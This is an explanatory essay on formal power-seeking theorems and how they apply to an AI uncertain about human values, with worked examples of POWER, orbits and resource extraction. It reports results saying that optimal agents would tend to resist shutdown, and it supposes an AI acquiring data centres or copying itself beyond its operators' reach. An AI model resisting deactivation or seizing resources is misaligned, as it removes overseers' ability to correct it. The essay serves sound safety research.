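# Power-seeking theorems and an AI's uncertainty about human values

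## What are the power-seeking theorems, and how could they describe an AI's own uncertainty?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI built to cure a disease and an AI built to count grains of sand would both do better by staying in operation and controlling more resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea and stated it in its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental aims because those aims raise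 the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that that statement conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that agents will therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

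Researchers have since tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved that an agent indifferent to what happens in some region of the world will still extract resources from it, provided that doing so returns at least the resources it uses and lets the agent do better elsewhere. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, for most goals an agent might have, it is optimal to keep options open and, if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, to avoid being shut down. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimal behaviour. It is enough that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect its choices towards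 the larger set of outcomes.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares' theorem holds for every goal that meets its conditions, however odd or improbable. The theorems of Turner and his co-authors show what holds for a majority of goals. This difference matters when the goals are an AI's guesses about what people want, rather than goals the AI itself might have.

### A small example

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a toy example. Suppose a household robot has finished its chores. It can switch itself off, or stay on and go to the hallway. From the hallway it must go either to the kitchen to cook or to the study to sort papers. Once it is off, in the kitchen or in the study, it stays that way. This example has the same structure as the Pac-Man example in Turner and Tadepalli, where one move ends the game at a ghost and the other leads on to a cherry or an apple.

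The positions are *states* and the robot's choices are *actions*. States, actions and the chances of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of an environment in this literature. A *reward function* assigns each state a number for how good it is. Here the starting point and the hallway get 0, and the three final states get 10, 6 and 0 in some order. A *policy* is a rule for which action the robot takes in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

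For each extra step it must wait for a reward, the agent multiplies that reward by the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Say the kitchen is worth 10 and being off is worth 6. The kitchen is one step further away, so the robot compares 10γ with 6 and stays on only if γ is above 0.6. With a lower γ, it would switch itself off even though it knew for certain that cooking was the better outcome. From here on, γ is close to 1, so the extra step hardly matters.

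The rewards 10, 6 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Together these form an *orbit*, the set of all versions of a reward function that result from swapping which states get which rewards. Being off is best in two of the six, and the robot should stay on in the other four. This is a small example of a result that holds for most goals, and it doesn't depend on what cooking or paperwork is.

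The six versions can also be treated as *value hypotheses*, candidate accounts of what the robot's owner wants. A Bayesian robot starts with a probability for each. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The result is its *value posterior*. Suppose the robot starts with one sixth on each hypothesis, and the owner says that one of the two jobs matters a great deal tonight and the other would do more harm than good. If the robot believes the remark, it rules out the four hypotheses on which being off is best or worst. The other two now have probability one half each. In one, the kitchen is worth 10 and the study 0, and in the other those values are swapped. Off is worth 6 in both. Then the robot notices an open cookbook on the counter. If that is three times as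 likely when the owner wants dinner as when the owner wants the papers sorted, the posterior becomes three quarters for the kitchen hypothesis and one quarter for the study hypothesis.

### Two readings of the same distribution

A probability distribution over reward functions can represent two different kinds of uncertainty. On the *observer reading*, a person is trying to predict an AI that has a definite goal and acts on it, but the person does not know what that goal is. On the *agent reading*, the AI is trying to serve people but does not know which of several reward functions describes what they want.

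Most of the literature treats the uncertainty as that of an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals. Bostrom presents convergent instrumental reasons as a way to predict a superintelligent agent's behavior when we know almost nothing about its final goals. He also discusses predicting its behavior from its designers' intentions or from a human template. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Their examples are an engineer who does not know exactly how someone has adjusted a system's reward, and a theorist reasoning about future agents whose details are unknown. They add that their results do not depend on such uncertainty. Even when the observer knows the reward function exactly, the theorems still apply to its orbit.

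In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney represents the observer's ignorance by treating an unknown goal as randomly generated. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations, and it must not rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance. Both conditions are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. The household robot's first beliefs, one sixth on each hypothesis, are also symmetric, though they rule out almost all other utility functions. Its beliefs after the owner's remark are not symmetric, because the remark singled out one state, off, as the middling one. An AI that has learned anything about what people value to that extent lacks the ignorance that justified the symmetry.

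Research on the agent reading includes *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), which studies an assistant that does not know which reward function it should optimise until a human reveals it later. The paper compares the assistant to a driver with no passenger yet, who waits within easy reach of many likely fares, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. The uncertainty is the driver's own, rather than that of an observer trying to guess the driver's hidden goal.

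The two readings use the same symbols, so a writer can easily switch between them without noticing. Thorstad, restating the 2019 theorems, describes the distribution as the agent's own credences about reward. Later in the same paper he objects that an agent maximises its actual values and not permutations of them, which makes sense only if the agent has definite values. The algebra is the same on both readings, but the prediction is different. On the observer reading, if staying on is best under two thirds of the probability, the observer should expect a two-thirds chance that the robot stays on. On the agent reading, a single robot holds all the hypotheses at once, and no general rule determines its decision from that two-thirds figure.

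An agent unsure of its values can still have a stable final goal for its instrumental reasoning to serve. It can aim to do what people want and be uncertain only about what that involves. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their final goals, because he expects them to revise their subgoals freely as they learn. The robot can therefore change its mind about dinner while keeping the same final goal.

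### Three quantities that come apart

An uncertain agent's situation involves three numbers, and much confusion comes from treating one as a stand-in for another.

The first is the total probability of the value hypotheses under which an action is best. Turner and colleagues call this optimality probability, and they use it in their results about which actions "tend to be optimal". It depends on which action is best under each hypothesis, but not on how much better that action is than the others.

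The *mean reward* is the average of the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that will learn nothing more, and wants to do as well as it can given its current beliefs, maximises this. The mean depends on how much an action gains or loses under each hypothesis, as well as on how probable the hypothesis is. For example, suppose an action gains 1 unit under hypotheses with a total probability of 0.9 and loses 100 under the rest. It is the best action with probability 0.9, but on average it loses 9.1. Thorstad's bank robbery example is roughly similar.

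Then there is the value of a state to an agent that will learn the true reward function once it gets there. Such an agent can fit its later choices to whatever it finds out, so the right calculation takes the best attainable value under each hypothesis and averages those. Turner and colleagues' measure POWER does this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

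V\* is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can collect under R starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the robot's house, the POWER of the hallway is the reward for the better room under each hypothesis, averaged over hypotheses, and the POWER of being off is the average reward for being off.

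| What the robot has to go on | Probability that staying on is best | Mean reward: off / kitchen / study | POWER of the hallway | POWER of being off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, six hypotheses | 2/3 | 5.33 / 5.33 / 5.33 | 8.67 | 5.33 |
| The owner's remark | 1 | 6 / 5 / 5 | 10 | 6 |
| The remark and the cookbook | 1 | 6 / 7.5 / 2.5 | 10 | 6 |

In the middle row, staying on is best under both remaining hypotheses, so the probability that it is best is 1. Yet a robot that expects no further information should switch itself off, because guessing which room to pick is worth 5 on average, while being off is worth 6 for certain. If the owner will tell the robot which room to choose when it reaches the hallway, it should stay on, because it can then count on 10. The owner's wishes and the robot's beliefs about them are the same in both cases, so the robot's choice depends on whether it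 expects to be told.

This also shows why results for most goals do not automatically carry over to an uncertain agent. The mean reward is itself a reward function, and here it assigns 6, 5 and 5. Of the three distinct ways to arrange those numbers, two favour staying on, as the theorem predicts, but the robot's mean reward is the third, which favours shutting down. By contrast, a theorem that holds for every reward function of some kind applies to any uncertain agent whose mean reward is of that kind.

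A policy that is best under every hypothesis is also best under the mean reward, because a fixed policy's value under the mean reward is the average of its values under the separate hypotheses. In the robot's house, the best first step is the same under every hypothesis but the best second step differs, so we can't infer that the shared first step is also best under the mean reward.

A move can also lead to a state with more POWER but have a lower optimality probability, even without any averaging of goals. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The move to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. It keeps an extra outcome within reach, but for most reward functions it is just a slower way to reach an outcome that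 the other move also leads to. So even a patient agent that knows its goal won't necessarily move to the state with the most POWER.

### Why the agent's reading matters

One attraction of building AI systems that are uncertain about human values is that uncertainty seems to give them a reason to check with people before doing anything drastic. The robot in the hallway has such a reason, since it should ask which room before it chooses. But if it knows it can ask there, it has no reason to ask before leaving the starting point, because going to the hallway is best under both hypotheses and no answer would change that step.

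In a house this is harmless, and probably what the owner would want. It is more worrying if the hallway is replaced by control of a data centre, a large sum of money, or copies of the AI on machines its operators cannot reach. These would help with almost any account of what people want, from curing diseases to leaving everyone alone in comfort. An AI could therefore be deeply unsure which account is right and still find that the same first move is best under all of them. Whether asking people would then be worth nothing depends on a later calculation, but uncertainty about what people want need not make the AI hesitate to acquire such resources. Turner and colleagues attach a related warning to their assistant model, in which preserving future options is part of the solution. An agent that shares an environment with people and maximises its own POWER may prevent them from correcting it,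 or may wander too far away for anyone to reach.

All of this assumes that the hypotheses agree, and they may not. People can object to an AI taking control of something regardless of what it does with it, much as a homeowner can object to a stranger in the hallway. A value hypothesis that includes this objection assigns a low reward to having taken control, so it disagrees with the others about the first step. If that hypothesis has enough probability, or the loss under it is large enough, the AI has a reason to ask before it acts. Thorstad thinks an agent with even an imperfect capacity for moral learning would come to hold values of this sort, and that counting permutations of its values tells us little about what it will do. He may be right about the permutations but too hopeful about the learning, because the weight an AI gives to people's objections depends on the evidence it learned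 from, and theorems about orbits don't determine that weight.

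## What do the theorems prove about most reward functions?

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compare the sets of futures that an agent's choices leave open. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a relabelled version of all the futures that another does, and perhaps more, then the first choice is at least as good for most reward functions. To prove this, Turner and colleagues needed exact definitions of a future, relabelling and "most". The definition of "most" determines how much we can infer from the result about an AI's beliefs.

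### Futures as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe a future by how often the agent visits each state. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s gives every state a weight. The weight is the expected number of visits, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit:

f(π, s) = the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state after t steps)

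If the household robot switches itself off, it spends one step at the starting point and every later step off. Its visit distribution has weight 1 on the starting point and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) on being off. If it cooks, the weights are 1 on the starting point, γ on the hallway and γ²/(1 − γ) on the kitchen.

A policy's total reward is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. It contains everything about the environment that matters to an agent choosing at s, and an optimal agent picks the member with the highest total under its reward function.

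Some visit distributions are never strictly best, whatever the reward function. If an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring rooms, alternating between them is never strictly best, because staying in the better room is at least as good. Such *dominated* visit distributions can be ignored in the theorems, and N(s) denotes the rest.

### POWER in a small environment

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an environment in which the agent has three moves from its starting state. It can enter a dead end, where it stays forever. It can go left, through an entrance, to a pair of states, L1 and L2. Or it can go right, through another entrance, to a pair of states, R1 and R2. On the right, it can stay in either state or move between them. On the left, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1.

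Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent has no choices at the dead end, so that state's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At R1 the agent can stay or move permanently to R2, so it gets the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so R1's POWER, the average of the larger draw, is 2/3.

L1 usually falls between the two. The agent can stay there or alternate between L1 and L2, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent can choose between two next states, so its POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, POWER falls to 7/12, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only half the time.

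For a patient agent, large changes in POWER come from moves that it can't easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

All these figures depend on the uniform distribution. If the distribution instead puts all its probability on one reward function, which gives 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else, then the dead end has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0, as Turner and colleagues point out. On the agent reading, an AI that is certain people want it switched off therefore has the most POWER when it is off. POWER computed from a value posterior measures how well the AI expects to be able to satisfy the values it thinks people may have, and this can be highest in a state where the AI controls nothing.

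### Relabelled copies, orbits and "most"

Turner and colleagues used relabellings of states to find a sense in which the dead end has less POWER than R1 whatever distribution one starts from. Let φ be the relabelling that swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Applying φ twice restores the original labels, so φ is an *involution*. A set A of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another set B if some involution maps B to a subset of A.

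From L1 the agent can stay or alternate. The swap turns these into staying at R1 and alternating between R1 and R2, both of which the agent can do from R1. It can also move from R1 to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left. So F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1) and at least one other element.

The same φ can relabel a reward function R. The new function, φ·R, gives R1 the reward that R gave to L1, and so on. The permutation φ can also relabel a probability distribution D over reward functions, by giving each φ·R the probability that D gave to R. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions we can get from D by permuting the states in this way.

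Now take any two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two different states, and call them f₁ and f₂. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥most f₂ when, for every distribution D in the class under study,

The orbit of D contains at least as many D′ with f₁ > f₂ as with f₁ < f₂.

They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Ties count for neither side, so the statement can hold even when f₁ equals f₂ for nearly every member. It does imply that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for at least half the members of every orbit.

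Proposition 6.6 is about POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of N(s′), then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

If N(s) also has a member that is not in the copy of N(s′), the reverse statement is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions, but not vice versa.

The proof rests on a swap. Take a reward function that gives 1 to both L1 and L2 and 0 to every other state. An agent at L1 collects 1/(1 − γ) and an agent at R1 collects nothing. Apply φ to the reward function, and the two totals change places. The general version starts from a distribution D under which s′ has more POWER than s, and shows that

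POWER(s) under φ·D ≥ POWER(s′) under D > POWER(s) under D ≥ POWER(s′) under φ·D.

The first step holds because everything worth doing from s′ has a relabelled counterpart from s, and the counterpart has the same value under φ·D as the original has under D. The middle step is the assumption. The last step follows from the same argument as the first with D and φ·D swapped, which works because φ is its own inverse. So each member of the orbit that favours s′ has a partner that favours s. No two members share a partner, because applying φ to a partner gives back only one member. Therefore, at least as many members favour s as favour s′.

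The argument only pairs off members of the orbit. It doesn't use the probability of any member, or how much more POWER one state has than the other.

Majorities of this kind can also form a cycle, so pairwise comparisons don't always produce a ranking. Suppose an orbit has three members, and options A, B and C are worth 1, 3 and 2 under the first member, 2, 1 and 3 under the second, and 3, 2 and 1 under the third. Then A beats B under two of the three members, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. Turner and colleagues warn that their pairwise results for the dead end, L1 and R1 do not show that most distributions agree on the order of all three.

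### From states to actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to choices between actions. Let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes action a in state s, and suppose F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′). Two conclusions then hold for every discount rate.

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then for most distributions a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′.
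- If the agent at s can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

Both reverse statements are false when γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and a allows a non-dominated future that has no counterpart under a′. In the small environment, going right meets all these conditions when compared with going left.

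The household robot doesn't meet these conditions. It can switch off in one step but needs two to reach the kitchen, and no relabelling of states removes that difference in timing. At γ = 0.5, with the starting point and hallway fixed at 0, even a kitchen worth 10 loses to an off state worth 6, so switching off is best in four of the six arrangements of 10, 6 and 0. If the robot must instead walk to a charging dock before it can switch off, the timings match. Swapping the dock with the hallway, and off with the kitchen, gives the required copy, and sorting papers is the extra future. Proposition 6.9 then applies at every discount rate.

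Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. One of their examples is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since the robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one. But a reward function that is indifferent to vases may produce a tie between breaking the vase and leaving it intact, so the result doesn't guarantee that an indifferent robot will avoid breaking it.

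### Patient agents and shutdown

When γ = 1, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so timing doesn't matter. A *recurrent state distribution* is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The household robot has three such distributions: always off, always in the kitchen and always in the study.

Let X and Y be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Theorem 6.13 has two conditions. X must contain a copy of Y, and the states that appear in X or Y must not appear in any of the other non-dominated recurrent state distributions. Then

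P(a member of X gives the best average reward) ≥most P(a member of Y does).

If X has a non-dominated member beyond the copy of Y, the reverse is false. When X is the kitchen and study and Y is the off state, this reproduces the result that the patient robot should stay on in four of the six arrangements.

Corollary 6.14 covers the case where Y is a single state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose the agent could stay forever in either state x or some other state. Then, for most distributions, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to give the best average reward as staying in x. If there is a third such state, the reverse is false. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so an agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters that state. Turner and colleagues therefore state that agents that maximize average reward would generally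 stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources.

The corollary also applies to the kitchen, since in most arrangements the patient robot doesn't end up cooking either. Shutdown stands out because the robot's first choice is between one outcome, being off, and two others, the rooms. Those numbers depend on how the modeller has divided the world into states. If the model distinguishes being off with the lights on or off, and with the door locked or unlocked, there are four ways to be off and still only two rooms. By Theorem 6.13, switching off is then optimal for most reward functions, even though a person's wishes about the robot would be the same under either model.

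POWER varies smoothly with the discount rate γ, so a move that gains POWER at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether a similar result holds for optimal actions.

### Why the agent need not be optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. They describe any decision procedure by a function p(X | θ), the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its settings are θ. The settings might be a reward function, a probability distribution or a single number.

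Let A be a smaller set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, whenever the settings θ make A more likely than B, the settings φ·θ make B more likely than A. This is the same swap as in the earlier proof. It follows that p(B | θ) ≥most p(A | θ), where the orbit is now the set of permuted settings.

The stronger, n-to-1 version uses n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. Each permutation must turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and the procedure must be allowed to have the permuted settings. Different permutations must never produce the same settings, even from different starting settings. If k members of an orbit favour A, the permutations then give at least nk distinct members that favour B. Turner and Tadepalli used this to prove a conjecture from the first paper. If going right leads to 500 times as many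 options as going left, then in each orbit right beats left for at least 500 times as many reward functions as left beats right.

A deliberately trivial example is set in the Pac-Man game. A chooser takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting. At 1 it goes to the ghost and dies, and at any other number it survives to reach some fruit. Five permutations each swap 1 with a different one of the other numbers, so the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by 5 to 1. This is true even though the chooser has no goals and no view about which outcome is better.

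The household robot can use other decision rules. The table gives the chance that a patient robot ends up off when the three final states are worth 10, 6 and 0 in some order. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six arrangements, and the last column compares the chance of staying on with the chance of switching off.

| Decision rule | Off is worth 10 | Off is worth 6 | Off is worth 0 | Arrangements that favour on / off / neither |
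|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Take the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Prefer better outcomes, with some randomness (Boltzmann, temperature 1) | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 5 (a satisficer) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Pick at random among all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Always switch off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 / 6 / 0 |

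A robot that tries to do as badly as possible stays on just as often as one that tries to do well, because minimising a reward function is the same as maximising its negative. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any rule that chooses between outcomes using only their expected utilities. The satisficer favours staying on in two arrangements, favours switching off in none, and is evenly split in the other four. It also meets the 2-to-1 standard, because the theorem compares only the arrangements that favour one option over the other. The last rule, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is the counterexample. Changing its settings never changes what it does, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

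### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player dodges traps and collects treasure in a temple with many rooms. The player has five actions, four of which are something other than "down". If an agent has a reward for each possible first action and maximises it, the agent therefore picks something other than "down" by a margin of 4 to 1. The same margin holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions at random and then keeps the one with the highest estimated reward.

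But if the player will die unless it goes down, an agent with rewards for final outcomes would tend to go down, because most outcomes require being alive. An agent with rewards for first actions would still tend to do something else. The tendency therefore depends on what the rewards are assigned to. An AI whose value hypotheses are about which actions are acceptable has a different orbit from one whose hypotheses are about how the world ends up, and the theorem can imply that the two tend towards opposite choices.

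Turner and Tadepalli take the outcome to be what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because it can then be in other rooms, with other scores and items. Among reward functions for the final screen, those that make a reward-maximising agent leave the room therefore outnumber those that make it stay by n to 1, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

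Their argument about learning algorithms is less formal. Suppose the reward is a sum of fixed amounts for each item the player holds at the end. An early deep-learning system called DQN could explore only the first room, so no choice of amounts would make it leave, which means it wasn't retargetable. A more capable algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. Suppose each item is worth a different positive amount. If the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two amounts would make the algorithm train an agent that fetches the sword. So an algorithm becomes retargetable only once it is capable enough to find the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable for this reason, and that the agents they produce will tend to seek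 power.

POWER similarly needs to account for what an agent can find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible policy. By that measure, an agent can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

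### What follows for a value posterior

Since an orbit can consist of whole distributions, these theorems cover every value posterior an AI could have. They also cover the decision rule of an AI that will learn nothing more and so maximises its mean reward. This rule is retargetable, with the posterior as its settings, because permuting a posterior permutes its mean reward in the same way. If switching off has the higher mean reward under one posterior, a swap produces a posterior under which staying on does. So for most permutations of any posterior, a patient agent that maximises its mean reward does at least as well by staying on.

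However, an AI has only one posterior, not all of its permutations. For example, after the owner's remark, the household robot is sure that off is worth 6. It also believes that one of the kitchen and the study is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, with each equally likely to be the valuable one. Permuting the three final states gives only three distinct posteriors, because swapping the kitchen with the study leaves the posterior unchanged.

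| Outcome worth 6 for certain | Probability that staying on is best / that off is best | POWER of the hallway / of off | Choice by mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (the robot's own beliefs) | 1 / 0 | 10 / 6 | Switch off |
| Kitchen | 1/2 / 1/2 | 8 / 5 | Stay on |
| Study | 1/2 / 1/2 | 8 / 5 | Stay on |

Each column is consistent with the theorems. Staying on is more likely to be best under one posterior and tied under the other two. It has higher POWER under all three. It has a higher mean reward under two, but not under the posterior that the robot actually has.

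The theorems apply directly to the AI's own beliefs when those beliefs are symmetric. Permuting symmetric beliefs changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member, and a result about most of the orbit is a result about that member. Two examples of symmetric beliefs are the belief that rewards are independent with the same distribution in every state, and the robot's first beliefs about its three final states. But symmetric beliefs also give every outcome the same mean reward, so an AI that has them and expects to learn nothing more is indifferent between switching off and any particular job. An AI with symmetric beliefs therefore has a reason to keep its options open only if it expects to learn more.

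Evidence enters the formal argument through Turner and Tadepalli's conditions. Their n-to-1 theorem requires that the procedure be allowed to have the permuted settings, and they say that their simpler version sets aside which settings are plausible. If we allow the robot only posteriors that make sense of what its owner said, the second and third rows of the table drop out. In the remaining row, mean reward favours switching off, and no permitted swap reverses this, so the decision rule is no longer retargetable.

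A prior that favours simple reward functions isn't symmetric either, but the swap still gives a weak result for it. Suppose each reward function's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. One can write the swapped version of a reward function that favours the narrower choice by adding a short program that performs the swap. If that program takes c bits, the reward functions that favour keeping options open have at least 1/2ᶜ times the probability of those that don't. Turner has derived a bound of this kind. With c = 20 it is about one in a million, and it gets weaker in complicated environments because the program needs more bits to describe the environment well enough to find the swap. The bound shows little more than that power-seeking reward functions have nonzero probability.

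### Limits, and Turner's later view

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling something true of "most" members of an orbit gives each member the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't also reward bad kinds of power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't prove it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) challenges the use of such theorems as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity.

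The mismatch between gaining POWER and acting optimally can also extend beyond a single distribution. A move can lead to more POWER for most distributions in an orbit without being optimal for most of them, which Turner and colleagues prove using the earlier example of an extra outcome on a slower route. For patient agents, gaining POWER and acting optimally do coincide at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common when actions are irreversible.

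The first paper's results also require a finite environment that the agent can observe in full. Random events can break the required symmetries if they affect one branch and not another. Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to infinite environments that the agent can only partly observe. Neither paper shows that an agent gains POWER at other people's expense. An AI can keep its own options open without reducing other people's, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking tends to disempower others.

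Turner has since become much more critical of how people use these results. A footnote in the second paper already cautions that training with a reward function adjusts a network's behaviour but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote of having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. Turner also wrote there, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", and cited both papers as evidence.

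The essay mainly argues against the claim that training will probably produce AIs that scheme against their developers because more of the possible goals would lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner compares this to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are about 100 million possible problems, and almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples get most of the others wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but such networks learn to add. The outcome depends on which functions training favours, and we can't learn that by counting them. The same is true of a value posterior, where the weight of each hypothesis depends on the evidence.

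Turner hasn't rejected the mathematics, and regards the second paper as closer to realistic agents than the first. In Turner's later view, the theorems do provide some information about agents that plan with their own utility function, as opposed to optimal policies for a training reward. An AI that plans with an explicit posterior over values would be such an agent. The objection that trained networks don't maximise reward would then be weaker in its case, but the objection to counting would be just as strong.

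## When does an agent take resources from parts of the world it does not care about?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove their results for every utility function that meets certain conditions. The results therefore apply to an AI's mean reward whenever it meets those conditions, even if the AI's beliefs are far from symmetric.

### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

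The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. Resources can be energy, matter or technology, such as a machine that turns one material into another. The resources the agent allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent keeps whatever it doesn't allocate. Regions affect one another only through this pool.

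The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts:

U(final state) = U₁(state of region 1) + U₂(state of region 2) + … + Uₙ(state of region n)

An agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Anything it does there serves only its goals in other regions.

Tarsney points out that these assumptions are quite specific. Because only the final state counts, an agent loses nothing by dismantling a region if it rebuilds the region before the end. If people object to the dismantling itself, the model can represent their objection only if the region's final state includes some record of the dismantling.

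### Cheap lunches

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that always returns the resources put into it and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' second theorem has three further conditions:

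- There is a cheap lunch in region i, and a plan for the other regions that leaves free whatever the lunch requires.
- The surplus from the lunch covers the extra resources that the plan needs, when it needs them.
- The plan achieves more than u in the other regions.

Every optimal strategy then extracts new resources from region i. Region i contributes the same constant c to the agent's utility whatever happens there, so a strategy that extracts nothing new from it can give at most u + c. Such a strategy can't be optimal, because the plan and the lunch together give more than u + c.

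Without the third condition, the agent may have no use for the extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' first theorem then shows only that at least one optimal strategy extracts something. An agent that already has all it can use may therefore leave the region alone, but its goals don't require it to.

Even if an AI could find far more energy in space, energy on Earth can still be worth taking when it takes few resources to collect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, their agent trades with people only while trading gets it more than taking their resources would.

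The theorems are about extracting resources, which need not be harmful. Putting solar panels on an unused roof would count as extraction, but flattening a house and getting nothing from it would not. We need a further premise about how the agent gets its resources before we can conclude anything about harm.

The third theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about region i will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and worst values that Uᵢ can take. If the plan achieves more than u + Δuᵢ in the other regions, every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i.

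### The Bit Universe

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' example, each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Each region has a weight of zero or more, and the agent's utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end.

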